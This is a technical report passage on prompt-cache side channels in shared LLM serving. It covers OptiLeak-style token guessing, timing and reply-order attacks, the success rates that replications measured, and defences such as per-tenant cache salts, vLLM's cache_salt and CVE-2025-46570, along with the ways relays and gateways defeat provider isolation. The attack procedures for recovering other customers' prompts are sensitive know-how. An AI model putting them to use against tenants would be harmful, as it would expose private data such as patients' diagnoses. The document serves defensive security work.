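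*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improves the guesser, which Song and colleagues had identified as the attack's main limit. It keeps PromptPeek's way of detecting a match but trains the guesser to predict specialist terms. The attacker knows the victim's field but not the template or the text. One example is a dishonest hospital employee who shares a model server with the hospital's doctors.

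In the first of two training stages, the guesser learns from public questions and answers in the same field. Most words in these texts are ordinary language, so it learns less about technical terms than one might expect. Training for longer made the guesser worse, and at one point the attack needed 3.7 times as many guesses as the baseline.

The second stage concentrates on what the authors call hard tokens, which they find automatically. The partly trained guesser reads each text in the training set and ranks every possible next token, and any correct token that ranks below a set place counts as hard. In "Patient presents skin rash", for example, the guesser ranked "skin" 478th. The method pairs each hard token w with the token l that the guesser wrongly considered most likely, and then trains the guesser to prefer w. It does this with direct preference optimisation, a common way of training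 models on pairs of better and worse answers, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

π is the probability that the guesser now gives a token after the preceding text, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the guesser raises the probability of the hard token relative to the token it previously rated most likely. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the guesser close to its earlier behaviour.

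The attacker accepts a guessed token if its reply came more than θm places ahead of the reply for every other guess, where m is the number of fillers on each side and θ is a setting between 0 and 1. In the surname example, the reply for "Lopez" came fourth and the reply for the next guess came eighth, a lead of four places. If no guess had matched, the first would have led by only one place.

The trained guesser's best result was on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, where a model with 3 billion parameters needed 12.48 times fewer requests per token than the same model without the training. Wang and colleagues also found clear improvements on two medical datasets and with guessers of up to 14 billion parameters. They conclude that earlier studies overestimated the effort the attack takes.

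In the clinic's case, the improvement would probably help recover the condition more than the patient's name. A model learns from medical texts that "asthma" is a likely word in a clinic's prompt, but those texts contain little that would help it predict a particular surname.

### Replications with three models

Yan and Zhang repeated both kinds of attack in 2026 on undefended SGLang servers. For the timing attack, they simplified the task to finding one hidden token among 467 candidates. For the order attack, they used OptiLeak on the sensitive tokens in prompts about patients, and counted a success if the guesser ranked the right token high enough and the order of replies revealed it.

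| Model | Timing attack, 467 candidates | Order attack, up to 100 guesses | Order attack, up to 1,000 | Order attack, up to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 92.4% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% | 29.2% | 48.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion | 6.2% | 24.1% | 38.9% | 67.6% |

The timing attack's success depends heavily on the size of the model, because a larger model takes longer to compute a token that isn't in the cache. Even a 6.2% success rate is far better than the 0.2% expected from picking a candidate at random. If these single-token rates held for each further token, the chance of recovering 20 in a row would be about 21% with the largest model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of recovering just five in a row would be 0.4%.

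The order attack works about as well on the smallest model as on the largest. This supports the distinction between the two signals, since the scheduler compares the lengths of the matches regardless of the model's speed. The guesser is again the main limit. Within 100 guesses, the attack found only about a quarter of the sensitive tokens, although most tokens in PromptPeek's tests had taken fewer than ten guesses.

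The figures for 10,000 guesses are probably too optimistic. For each token, Yan and Zhang sent only the batch of up to 50 candidates that contained the right one. A real attacker might have to send 200 batches to reach it, any of which could produce a false match or help push the victim's prompt out of the cache. As in their test with names and conditions, the servers handled one request at a time, which also favours the attacker.

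### The dispute over commercial services

Gu and colleagues considered the same token-by-token search during their audit of commercial APIs but could not carry it out. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and they could not repeat a measurement without hitting their own cached copy of the prompt. They also criticised the experiment by Song and colleagues because it ran locally without network delay, assumed that the attacker knew what kind of prompts to expect, required the attacker to clear the cache, and took more than 200 measurements per token in the version they had read. They concluded that such attacks were unlikely to threaten real users at the time, but did not rule out later ones succeeding.

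Song and colleagues address some of this in the fourth version of their paper. They reduce the number of queries per token to 111, and the attacker clears the cache with ordinary requests instead of an operator-only command. They also argue that more attempts can average out network noise, as in earlier remote attacks on processor caches. But each additional reading needs a clean cache, and for ethical reasons they did not try to force evictions on a commercial service. Their one demonstration on a commercial service confirmed which known documents a user had uploaded, which is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt.

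Without forced evictions, the attacker has to wait for entries to expire. Song and colleagues say this takes about five minutes without use at OpenAI and Anthropic. Different guesses for the same token don't interfere, so the attacker could test them all in parallel, but ten readings of each guess would still take about 50 minutes per token, or nearly 17 hours for 20 tokens. A minimum length for caching is an even greater obstacle. If a service caches only prompts of more than 1,024 tokens, as OpenAI does, an attacker who starts from nothing gets no signal until they have guessed more than a thousand tokens correctly. They could avoid this only if they already knew a long preamble and started guessing after it.

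Wang and colleagues attribute the large number of guesses needed in earlier work to attackers who had not optimised their guesses, and cite Gu and colleagues as an example. This answers only part of the objection, because better guesses don't make a single cached token any easier to detect. Observing the order in which replies arrive might make detection easier, since it doesn't require precise timing, but it works only if the provider's scheduler prioritises requests with long cache matches and the attacker can send enough filler requests to form a queue.

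The attacker's requests also have to reach the server that holds the victim's entry. Wu and colleagues tested only one server and left this problem to future work. Wang and colleagues expect it to become less of an obstacle as large operators, including Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, keep cached entries in pools that many servers share. Such pools would also keep entries longer.

A busy service would make the timing signal less reliable too. Abu Bakar compared reply times for the same prompts before and after the server had cached them. The cached prompt was faster in 79% of pairs with no added load and in 63% with two background workers. A majority vote over nine independent readings would be right 98% of the time without the added load and 80% with it, according to the study's formula. An attacker with 80% accuracy per token would recover ten tokens in a row in about one attempt in ten.

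Gu and colleagues expected the attack to be easier when the attacker knows the template and lacks only the personal details, and the later experiments support this. An attacker who knows the clinic's preamble needs to recover only a few tokens, starting at the patient's name, so errors have less chance to accumulate. The attacker still has to finish before the server evicts the line, and can't make the clinic send it again, as they could with a chatbot's system prompt.

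## How per-tenant cache scoping removes the leak

All these attacks work because an engine's cache key depends on the text of a prompt and not on who sent it. The fix is to make the tenant part of the key, so that one tenant's requests can't match another's cache entries.

### Adding the tenant to the key

In a block cache such as vLLM's, the operator adds the tenant's salt to the input of the first hash:

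h_0 = H(salt, tokens of block 0)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j)

Only the first line is new. Each later hash takes the previous one as input, so the salt changes every key in the chain. A reviewer asked why the salt went into only the first block, and dr75 (2025), who wrote this code for vLLM, replied that adding it to the others would not improve anything.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models, describes the salt as an invisible first word on every prompt, so two tenants' prompts differ from the start. The salt never reaches the model, so it can't affect the reply. Tinfoil compares the method to "double keying" in web caches, which is essentially what Chrome did when it added the visited site to the key of each stored file.

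Suppose the second customer guesses the clinic's short prompt exactly. The table shows its four-token blocks with invented two-character hashes.

| Block | Tokens in both prompts | Key without salts | Clinic's key | Second customer's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | You assist the staff | 4f | a9 | 3c |
| 1 | of a clinic . | b2 | 17 | e0 |
| 2 | Patient : Maria Lopez | 90 | 5d | 88 |
| 3 | . Condition : asthma | 6e | c4 | 21 |

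Without salts, the engine looks for 4f, b2, 90 and 6e, finds all four, and replies quickly. With salts, it looks for 3c, finds nothing and computes the whole prompt, as it would for a wrong guess. It then stores the result under 3c, e0, 88 and 21. If the second customer repeats the guess, it will hit only because of their own first attempt. The clinic's next request about Maria Lopez still hits a9, 17, 5d and c4.

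For a radix tree, Addagada proposes a separate root for each tenant. SGLang gets the same result with a single root. *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management* quotes source code in which each node keeps its branches in a dictionary, keyed by a branch's first token, or by its first page of tokens if pages hold more than one. If a request has an extra key, such as a salt, the engine looks up the pair (extra key, first token) instead. The clinic's branch then starts at (clinic's salt, "You") and the second customer's at (another salt, "You"), so the two branches stay separate. According to a code walk-through published by Mintlify, the engine also includes the extra key when it stores a finished request.

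An application that caches complete replies to identical prompts can also prefix its cache key with the tenant's salt. A semantic cache instead needs an index divided by tenant.

### Why more probes do not help

The argument that separate keys stop the leak has four steps:

1. The engine stores each entry under a key that includes the salt of the tenant whose request created it.
2. When the second customer sends a probe, the engine computes the keys to look up from the second customer's salt.
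3. Keys computed from different salts never coincide, so the probe can match only entries that the second customer's own requests created.
4. Whether the probe hits therefore depends only on what the second customer has sent, and on which of those entries the engine has since evicted.

If the clinic had asked about diabetes instead of asthma, the second customer would have seen the same hits and misses. The clinic can still cause evictions by filling the memory, but those evictions depend on how much new text it sends, not on the text's content.

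More probes can help an attacker detect a small timing gap, but with separate cache keys for each tenant, there is no gap between right and wrong guesses about a clinic's prompt, so extra probes don't help. The attacker may still guess that the prompt mentions asthma, but has no way to check.

The attack based on the order of replies fails for the same reason. SGLang's scheduler may still give priority to requests with long matches, but it now counts only matches with the tenant's own cache entries. If the second customer tries prompts with three different surnames, all three prompts match equally far, whichever surname the clinic has used.

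Other measures make the timing signal harder to exploit but don't remove it. Large blocks, for example, protect free text but not a form whose template the attacker knows. Addagada concludes that making one kind of attack harder does not necessarily make the others harder, whereas a salt removes the signal they all depend on.

Clearing the cache at the end of each session is also only a partial defence, because an attacker can probe while the session is active. In Addagada's simulation, with this defence in place, an attack that compares patterns of reply times still had a success rate of 19.5%, and one that fills in the fields of a form had a rate of 9.8%.

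Defences that only make attacks harder also weaken as attacks improve. A better guesser, such as OptiLeak's, needs fewer requests, which seriously undermines a request limit but makes no difference if the operator keeps each tenant's cache entries separate.

### Setting the salt

The clinic is safe only if its requests carry a salt. If they don't, the engine puts their entries in a common pool, where any other request without a salt can hit them. If the service lets customers choose their own salts, one that others can guess, such as the clinic's name, doesn't protect the clinic either, because the second customer can send the same one. The server can prevent both mistakes by setting the salt itself from the customer's verified identity and discarding any salt the customer supplies.

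Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for distributing requests among engines, supports per-tenant cache scoping. A gateway in front of it can write the tenant's identity into the x-tenant-id header, which overrides any cache salt in the request body. NVIDIA warns that the salt is "an isolation key, not an authentication or authorization mechanism", so the gateway has to verify the identity before writing it.

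The header doesn't work for every kind of request. Dynamo's classification and pooling endpoints ignore it and read the salt only from the request body, so the gateway would have to rewrite the body as well. Embedding requests can't carry a salt. This is a significant gap if the engine caches them, because the leaks the Stanford audit found at OpenAI and Azure were in embedding models. An operator who serves embeddings through Dynamo would have to separate tenants in another way, such as running a separate engine for each.

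Customers must also be unable to bypass the gateway. vLLM's *Security* guide explains that the engine's built-in API key protects only some of the server's addresses. Anyone who can reach the server can run the model without a key through others, such as /invocations. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a server that sits in front of the engine and forwards only approved requests. The proxy is also a good place to add the salt, since it has the customer's identity, which the engine usually lacks.

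If the gateway overwrites every salt, it matters less whether anyone else knows the clinic's. Secrecy becomes essential as soon as one route lets customers supply their own. The original proposal for vLLM, by dr75, in *Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*, specifies salts of 256 bits, which nobody could find by trial and error if they are random. Addagada instead derives them with HMAC, a standard method of hashing with a secret key K:

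salt = HMAC_K(tenant's identifier)

The server can recompute a tenant's salt for every request, so it doesn't need to store salts. Someone who knows the clinic's identifier but not K can't compute the clinic's salt. Addagada measured 1.6 microseconds for computing a salt, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary hash. This adds 1.3 microseconds to each request, however long the prompt is. A cache hit on the 2,119-token preamble saves about 90,000 times as much time.

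A developer who can't change the engine can imitate a salt by starting every prompt with a string unique to each tenant. Addagada notes that a tenant identifier near the beginning of the prompt gives almost complete isolation without cryptography. But this protects the clinic only if other customers can't guess the identifier, because anyone who guesses it can put it at the start of their own prompts.

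Even a random string in the prompt is weaker than a salt if the engine matches prompts token by token. The engine compares a salt as a whole, so a nearly correct guess gives an attacker no information. A string in the prompt can match partially, and an attacker who can detect partial matches could recover it one token at a time. For ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000, this would take at most 1.5 million guesses, compared with about 7 × 10^51 to guess all ten at once.

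### Preventing hash collisions

The third step of the argument holds only if nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Early versions of vLLM did not guarantee this because they used Python's built-in hash function, which is designed for speed, not security. For the first block, vLLM used None in place of a previous hash. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that this function has returned a predictable constant for None since Python 3.12.

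An attacker who can predict hashes and knows something about the prompts in use could try to construct a different prompt with the same hash. The engine would then reuse cached data computed from other text, according to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions*. This could be worse than a timing leak because it could change the output another customer receives. Salts would not necessarily prevent it, because a salt is only another input to the hash.

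vLLM then began to start its hashes from a random number that changes every time the server starts. When dr75 submitted the code for salts, a reviewer wondered how much they would add to this, though the reviewer withdrew the question after learning of the attack. The random number makes hashes hard to predict, but all customers share it, so identical text still gets identical keys. Only a value that differs between tenants can keep their entries apart.

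Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, by default. With 256-bit hashes, the chance of any accidental collision among a trillion blocks is about 4 × 10^-54, and nobody knows a practical way to produce one deliberately.

The extra security of SHA-256 adds little time. In a benchmark posted in the vLLM forum thread *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, hashing 50,000 tokens took 0.34 milliseconds with Python's function and 2.0 milliseconds with SHA-256, not counting the conversion of tokens into bytes. Computing the keys and values for the same number of tokens would take more than two seconds at the rate estimated for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100.

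Operators can still choose xxHash, which is faster but not cryptographic. vLLM warns that a collision could leak private information between tenants. Saving a millisecond or two on a very long prompt hardly justifies that risk for a service whose customers don't trust one another. SGLang's tree avoids the problem by comparing the tokens and extra keys directly.

### Applying the scope to every cache

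Many services also keep cached entries outside the GPU, in ordinary memory or on disk. *LMCache* (2025) presents software that moves keys and values out of vLLM and SGLang and shares them across engines and requests. If such a store indexes entries by the engine's salted hashes, the tenants remain separate. If it indexes them by the tokens alone, the second customer's guess misses in GPU memory but then hits the clinic's entry in the outer store. Loading that entry takes longer than a hit in GPU memory but may still be much faster than recomputing it, so the response time may still reveal the match.

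A cache can have namespaces without separating tenants. vLLM (2026) describes PegaFlow, a cache server that several engines can share. Its namespaces allow different models, hardware configurations and engine versions to use the same server. Two clinics that use the same model on the same engine would need further separation by tenant.

Operators have to check several components, as NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo shows. With the vLLM and TensorRT-LLM engines, Dynamo applies the salt both in the engine and in the router, which looks for a server that already holds a matching prompt. With SGLang, the guarantee covers ordinary text generation but not storage extensions, dedicated workers for images and other media, or LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that customise a model. SGLang support also requires a development build of Dynamo, so updating SGLang alone isn't enough.

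An operator can test the whole system the way the Stanford team tested commercial services, by sending a prompt from one account and repeating it from another. The test should also cover entries that have left the processor's memory, since a test on fresh entries would not reveal a leak in the outer store.

### CVE-2025-46570 and vLLM's cache_salt option

vLLM gained its salt option in spring 2025. dr75 proposed it at the beginning of April, and the project accepted the code on 30 April. A request can now include a field called cache_salt, and it shares entries only with requests that have the same value. The proposal also described separate salts for individual messages, which would let customers share a public opening, but the project began with one salt per request because that was much simpler to build.

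During the review, dr75 noticed that vLLM's older engine, V0, would accept the new field and ignore it, so customers would have believed they were protected when they weren't. The final version returns an error instead.

The public advisory for the timing leak, CVE-2025-46570, appeared on 28 May. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, has a copy titled *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, which includes the test results. The testers ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100 with blocks of two tokens instead of the usual 16. For each prefix length, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen cache miss takes longer than a randomly chosen hit.

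With a matching prefix of eight tokens, this chance was 99%. With one token it was 57.1%, which the advisory treats as enough to distinguish hits from misses reasonably well, although guessing would give 50%. It is also unclear how a single token could match in a cache that stores only full two-token blocks. The eight-token result is more convincing because, at the estimated 0.45 milliseconds per token for a model of this size, an eight-token match saves about 3.6 milliseconds, which is easy to detect on a quiet server.

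The official entry, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates the severity at 2.6 out of 10 (low), partly because the attack is complex and reveals limited information. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment on the day of publication that lists no known exploitation. The score is for the software in general and doesn't reflect what a particular customer puts in its prompts, so it doesn't account for the clinic's risk that a single confirmed guess could reveal a diagnosis.

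The patch for CVE-2025-46570 added the cache_salt option, but requests without a salt still share cache entries with each other. An operator who upgrades and changes nothing else therefore still has the leak. NVD's *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025) nevertheless describes the problem as "patched in version 0.9.0", and a security scanner that checks version numbers would report the server as fixed. Addagada measured the gap between cache hits and misses on vLLM 0.26, long after the patch.

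vLLM's documentation still describes salting as optional, and adds that it offers protection "without compromising performance". This is accurate for the time needed to compute the keys, but tenants do lose the speed-up they would have had from one another's prompts.

### Defaults in other software

The other engines follow the same pattern. SGLang uses the plain token as its key when a request has no extra key, so customers share entries by default. According to SGLang, its session_id field only labels entries so that the engine evicts those of an active session later than others. An operator who set only this field would have no isolation between sessions.

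A pull request by chang-l (2025) added a cache_salt field to TensorRT-LLM, citing vLLM's proposal and the risk of prompt theft. TensorRT-LLM rejects an empty salt. Dynamo treats an empty salt as absent, so the request goes into the common pool unless another field supplies a salt. Rejecting an empty salt is safer because if a gateway fault leaves the field blank, it causes a visible error instead of an unnoticed leak.

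Dynamo also handles requests without a salt as it did before. Weights & Biases' hosted service likewise lets requests with identical openings share a cache by default where the engine allows it, so customers who want isolation have to send a salt.

These defaults suit a company that runs a model for a single team, where sharing a cache is harmless and saves work. On a service with many customers, they make whoever sets up the gateway responsible for keeping tenants' caches separate. It would be safer for the gateway to refuse any request whose tenant it can't identify.

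### Attack success with separate caches

Yan and Zhang tested isolation against real attacks on SGLang servers. They tried two methods, giving each tenant a separate part of the tree and using salts. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the same three models as before, with the largest number of guesses allowed.

| Attack | Shared cache | Separate trees | Salts |
|---|---|---|---|
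| One hidden token, from reply times | 6.2–92.4% | 0.5–1.0% | 0.0% |
| Patient's name and condition, from reply times | 0.0–59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One sensitive token, from the order of replies | 67.6–81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The small remainder with separate trees is probably luck, since a random choice would sometimes be right. Yan and Zhang also describe these results as the floor for random guessing. The rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 trials per model, so 1.0% would mean two successes.

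The same quiet servers had leaked without isolation, so noise can't explain why the attacks failed. The results confirm that these two implementations work as intended. They can't prove that isolation will withstand every future attack, but the argument based on the cache keys doesn't depend on which attack is used.

Addagada reports a 0% success rate for three attacks against salted keys, but this result follows from how the simulation was built. For the attack that compares reply times, the simulation sets every hit to 5 milliseconds and every miss to 50. With separate salts, every probe misses by definition, and identical times can't match any pattern, so the attack would fail no matter how many trials were run.

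Addagada acknowledges this, calling the 0% an "analytic control" and basing the security claim on the hash function. Addagada also describes salting as the necessary and sufficient part of the study's defence. The simulation can't show that it is necessary in general, because giving each tenant a physically separate cache would work just as well.

### What tenants can still learn about one another

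Tenants with separate cache keys can still share hardware. In vLLM, all tenants' entries share one pool of memory, and the engine evicts the least recently used entries, whoever owns them. A tenant can use these evictions to measure how busy the others are.

A customer can estimate how heavily all customers together use a shared cache by storing texts of their own at different times and later checking which are still there. Suppose the cache holds 1.25 million tokens and the oldest text still there was last used ten minutes ago. All customers together have then used entries for about 1.25 million tokens in ten minutes, or roughly 2,100 tokens per second. Without knowing the cache's size, the customer could still tell busy hours from quiet ones.

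Queueing delays give similar information. On a server where only the clinic and the second customer are active, the second customer might notice when the clinic sends a request and roughly how much work it causes. Sun and Xiao found that a hit also speeds up the requests behind it, so if the clinic's request hits the clinic's own cache, the second customer's next request may start sooner. The second customer might then infer that the clinic had repeated a long text, but not which text.

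The remaining leak reveals much less than the original, because the second customer can't test guesses about the words in another customer's prompt. It could still matter in unusual cases, such as when a law firm's sudden activity at night suggests that a deal is close. Giving each tenant a fixed share of memory would stop tenants from evicting one another's cache entries, but only separate processors would also stop them from delaying one another's requests. Both use hardware less efficiently.

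Cache scoping also doesn't prevent leaks that don't involve the cache. Yan and Zhang mention attacks that use the lengths of tokens in an encrypted reply, or timing differences caused by speculative decoding, a technique for generating several tokens at once. Someone who can observe the clinic's network traffic could try these attacks even if the clinic had a server to itself.

The most important remaining leak is between people in the same scope, who can still probe one another. If all the clinic's staff share one salt, a receptionist can check whether a doctor has asked about Maria Lopez and asthma. The receptionist also knows the template and the patients, so they can guess prompts much more easily than a stranger could. If the clinic offers its patients a chatbot under the same salt, the patients can probe the staff and one another too.

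### Choosing the scope

An operator can use the same mechanism for a scope of any size by changing what goes into the salt.

| Scope | Salt derived from | Who can probe the doctor's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Session | organisation, user and conversation | nobody outside the conversation |
| User | organisation and user | anyone using the doctor's account |
| Workspace | organisation and workspace | colleagues in the same workspace |
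| Organisation | organisation | all the clinic's staff |
| Everyone | no salt | every customer of the service |

If everybody has their own account, session scope adds little privacy beyond user scope, because people already know what they have asked. It helps when several people share one login, as on a reception computer. But it also makes the engine recompute the preamble for every new conversation.

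Session scope still preserves much of the reuse. Each new prompt in a conversation repeats everything said so far and adds the latest message, so the engine can reuse almost all of it. Addagada describes this history as the largest source of cache hits, and all of those hits occur within one conversation.

A workspace is a subdivision of an organisation's account, usually for a team or a project. Scoping the cache to a workspace makes sense when teams have different access rights. If the clinic's psychiatrists keep records that other staff aren't allowed to open, an organisation-wide cache would let those staff test guesses about the records. With a separate workspace for psychiatry, only the psychiatrists could test such guesses.

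Organisation scope suits a group whose members may all read one another's prompts, and it lets them share the most work. The safest rule is to make the scope no wider than that group. Addagada leaves the choice to each operator because it depends on the deployment.

Whichever scope the operator chooses, the server must derive the salt from an identifier that is unique across the whole service. If it used "user 17" alone, user 17 at the clinic and user 17 at another company would share a cache. Including the organisation in the input, as in the table, prevents this.

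## Where services draw the cache boundary, and where it fails

The large model providers now tie each prompt cache to a customer account, so a stranger with a separate account should not be able to hit the clinic's entries. But they define the account differently. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and by the region where it processes the data. Azure separates them by subscription, according to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*. Google names the project as the boundary for Gemini, according to Sun and colleagues' August 2026 comparison of providers' documentation.

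Companies that host open models are less explicit about who shares a cache. Cloudflare's *Powering the agents* describes a discount on cached tokens for Workers AI, the company's service for running such models, but its description of the cache doesn't mention who shares it. Doubleword's *Prompt caching* describes an opt-in cache that all of an organisation's API keys share, and an automatic one whose scope it doesn't specify.

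| Service | Cache scope | Lifetime | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | organisation and region | at least 30 minutes or 12 hours | lifetime, what to cache, a key for each customer; no manual clearing |
| OpenAI, earlier models | organisation and region | usually 5–10 idle minutes, or up to 24 hours | retention on some models, a key for each customer; no manual clearing |
| Anthropic, direct API | workspace | 5 minutes or 1 hour | whether to cache, what to cache, lifetime |
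| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | subscription | usually 5–10 idle minutes, or up to 24 hours | – |
| Google, Gemini | project | set by the customer for explicit entries | creating and deleting explicit entries |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude models | organisation | – | – |
| DeepSeek | user (2024) | – | – |
| Cloudflare Workers AI | not stated | – | – |
| Doubleword, opt-in cache | organisation | renewed while in use | what to cache |

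A dash means the answer isn't clear from the documents cited here. The DeepSeek entry is based on the company's position at the time of the Stanford audit in 2024. The Bedrock entry comes from Anthropic's documentation, so it doesn't cover the other models Amazon offers.

Anthropic has narrowed its cache scope since that audit, when members of an organisation shared a cache. None of the sources here dates the change, but Sun and colleagues report that by August 2026 Anthropic's documentation described a separate cache for each workspace on the direct API and two partner platforms. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party summary, identifies the two as Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. A separate workspace for the clinic's psychiatrists would isolate their cache only on these three platforms, because on Bedrock the whole organisation still shares one.

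Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* describes caches for Claude models on Google's cloud as limited to one project, while Anthropic's documentation describes them as limited to one organisation. The clinic should plan for organisation-wide caches unless a test shows otherwise.

### Controls inside an account

People within the same scope can still probe one another for as long as a cache entry lasts. In Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the default lifetime is five minutes, and each use renews it free of charge, so the line about Maria Lopez expires five minutes after the staff last used it. OpenAI's newer models keep an entry for at least 30 minutes. A developer who requests 12 hours for a whole prompt to keep the preamble cached also keeps the patient's line that long. OpenAI allows a separate lifetime for each part of a prompt, which avoids this.

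The clinic can also keep patients' lines out of the cache. On GPT-5.6 and later, a developer can mark where caching should stop, and OpenAI caches nothing after the last mark. With a single mark after the preamble, the clinic gets most of the saving, and a receptionist has no cached patient line to test. Anthropic offers similar marks.

By default, GPT-5.6 and later models store a prompt up to the end of its latest message. A later prompt can match only at one of these endpoints, so a receptionist who has the patient and condition right but the doctor's question wrong gets no hit on that message. This also prevents the token-by-token search, because a correct partial guess misses the cache just as a wrong one does. GPT-5.5 places its endpoints 2,048 tokens apart, which has much the same effect.

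OpenAI's other control is a field called prompt_cache_key, which an application can use to label each request with the customer it belongs to. OpenAI recommends a separate key for each customer to help prevent "cache-hit probing", its term for the attack in this report's clinic example. When Sun and colleagues read the documentation in August, it described the field only as a way to improve routing and hit rates.

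It is not entirely clear what the key separates. OpenAI describes it in one place as separating "cache reuse", but elsewhere mostly refers to separate "cache accounting", meaning the cached-token counts and the bill. The two can differ. OpenAI warns that a request billed at the cached rate doesn't necessarily reuse stored tensors or run faster. If the key separated only the accounting, a customer could learn nothing about other customers from the counts but might still learn something from the reply times. An application developer can check by sending long random prompts under one key, resending them under another, and comparing the second set of delays with those for new prompts.

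### One account for many customers

Tenants who share one account with the provider, as the users of Song and colleagues' document-summarising application did, remain exposed even if the provider enforces its cache boundary perfectly. If the vendor of the clinic's assistant serves every clinic from one OpenAI organisation, giving each clinic its own API key doesn't help, because OpenAI shares the cache between all keys in an organisation.

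Providers limit how many separate accounts a company can have, so a vendor may not be able to fix the leak by giving each clinic its own. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request, and that Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation. If a vendor has more customers than separate scopes, some customers must share one.

Suppose a vendor spreads 1,000 clinics evenly over 100 Anthropic workspaces. Each workspace then holds ten clinics, and the number of pairs that share a cache is

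100 × (10 × 9 / 2) = 4,500

out of 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.9%. This is far better than putting everyone in one workspace, but each clinic can still probe nine others. A hit also reveals more in a small group. If a clinic gets a hit on Maria Lopez, she is probably a patient at one of nine clinics instead of one of 999, and local knowledge might identify which. Sun and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat sharing within a narrow pool as the more serious disclosure.

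The same problem arises when the vendor buys its access from a relay. Fahey tested whether the shared credentials of one relay, OpenRouter, undo the isolation that providers promise. Fahey found cache reuse between accounts on routes that used OpenRouter's own credentials, but none when each customer supplied their own provider key.

Sun and colleagues reproduced the contrast on one OpenRouter route. One account read the other's entries in all five tests with the relay's credentials, but in none of five with separate provider keys. Each account still hit its own entries when using separate keys. This rules out a cache that the provider shares among all its direct customers, which would have produced cross-account hits in both cases. Using separate keys also changes the route and the capacity a request runs on, so the credential may not be the only cause.

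### The five gateways in KeyPooling

To find where a customer's identity gets lost, Sun and colleagues examined gateways, the programs that relays run to log customers in, choose a provider and forward requests. They found 29 open-source gateways, read the code of six and ran five: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. In each of the five, they created two customers and assigned both to the same provider account.

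The researchers used a recorder between the gateway and the provider to check which credential each request carried. They also used it to confirm that every request reached the provider, so a hit couldn't come from finished replies stored in the gateway. They then ran their four-request test, in which customer B sends a long random prompt that customer A has just sent. On OpenAI, B's reply showed 1,408 cached tokens through every gateway. On Anthropic, where the researchers enabled caching in each request, it showed between 1,066 and 1,074.

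These ten results confirm that customers with separate gateway accounts still share a cache when the gateway uses one provider account. The researchers chose this configuration, so the results don't show how common it is among ordinary gateways. All five programs can also give a customer exclusive use of a provider credential. When the researchers set up two separately scoped provider accounts on NewAPI and LiteLLM, B's cache hits disappeared.

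The evidence about ordinary installations comes mainly from the programs' code. By default, none of the five programs uses the customer's identity to choose a provider credential. For example, NewAPI picks a credential at random for each request, and uni-api takes them in turn. An operator who buys ten credentials to separate ten clinics, but changes no other setting, therefore still sends different clinics' requests through the same credentials.

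With such random selection, the preamble soon reaches every credential's cache because the clinic sends it constantly, but a patient's line sent once reaches only one. If the ten credentials have separate caches, a single probe has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the cache that holds that line. More probes would improve the odds but would also leave the attacker's own copies in the caches they reach.

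The problem also occurs on live relays. Sun and colleagues found four suitable services running NewAPI or Sub2API, and three of them let one customer read another's cache entries on at least one route. At the two running Sub2API, this happened in only two of nine and one of eight valid tests, which is consistent with requests being spread over several credentials. The researchers tested the services they could access, so three out of four is not an estimate for relays in general. They found no suitable service running any of the other three programs.

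All these results use the cached-token count in the reply. The study provides almost no evidence that an attacker could have got the same results by timing. In an older set of 380 replies, the time to a complete reply barely distinguished hits from misses, with a score of 0.518 where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers had not measured the time to first token, so this doesn't rule out a timing attack.

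On one live relay, the counts were precise enough to reconstruct a short part of another account's prompt. The researchers controlled both accounts. The victim account sent a prompt ending in eight secret words, each chosen from a list of four. The attacker account compared the count for each candidate with the count for a similar prompt that the victim had never sent, to separate the victim's cached text from the attacker's own copies. It recovered all eight words, one of 65,536 possible sequences, in 128 requests. In a second run without the victim's prompt, the count did not increase for any candidate.

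This goes further than the Stanford team's attempt on commercial services, but the conditions were much easier because the attacker knew the four possible words and each was a single token. Two runs with eight candidates per word had to stop because one request missed the cache. With a list of 2,048 words, the same procedure would need 49,184 requests for eight words, and Sun and colleagues found no relay stable enough to recover arbitrary text.

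### The clinic's prompt through a reseller

Suppose the clinic's vendor and the second customer each have an account with the same relay, which sends everything to OpenAI from one organisation.

1. The clinic asks about Maria Lopez. The vendor adds the preamble and sends the prompt to the relay.
2. The relay checks the vendor's key, replaces it with its own and forwards the prompt. OpenAI stores the processed prompt for the relay's organisation.
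3. The second customer sends an exact guess of the same prompt through their own relay account.
4. The relay replaces that key too, so OpenAI sees two requests from one organisation and reuses the stored work.
5. The relay passes back the reply, which arrives early and may include the number of cached tokens.

OpenAI has kept its promise not to share caches between organisations, and the preamble has already taken the prompt past the 1,024-token minimum.

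To keep the clinic's cache entries separate, the relay has to pass on an identity that the provider uses both to store and to look up entries. This can be a separate organisation or workspace, or a customer label such as OpenAI's prompt_cache_key.

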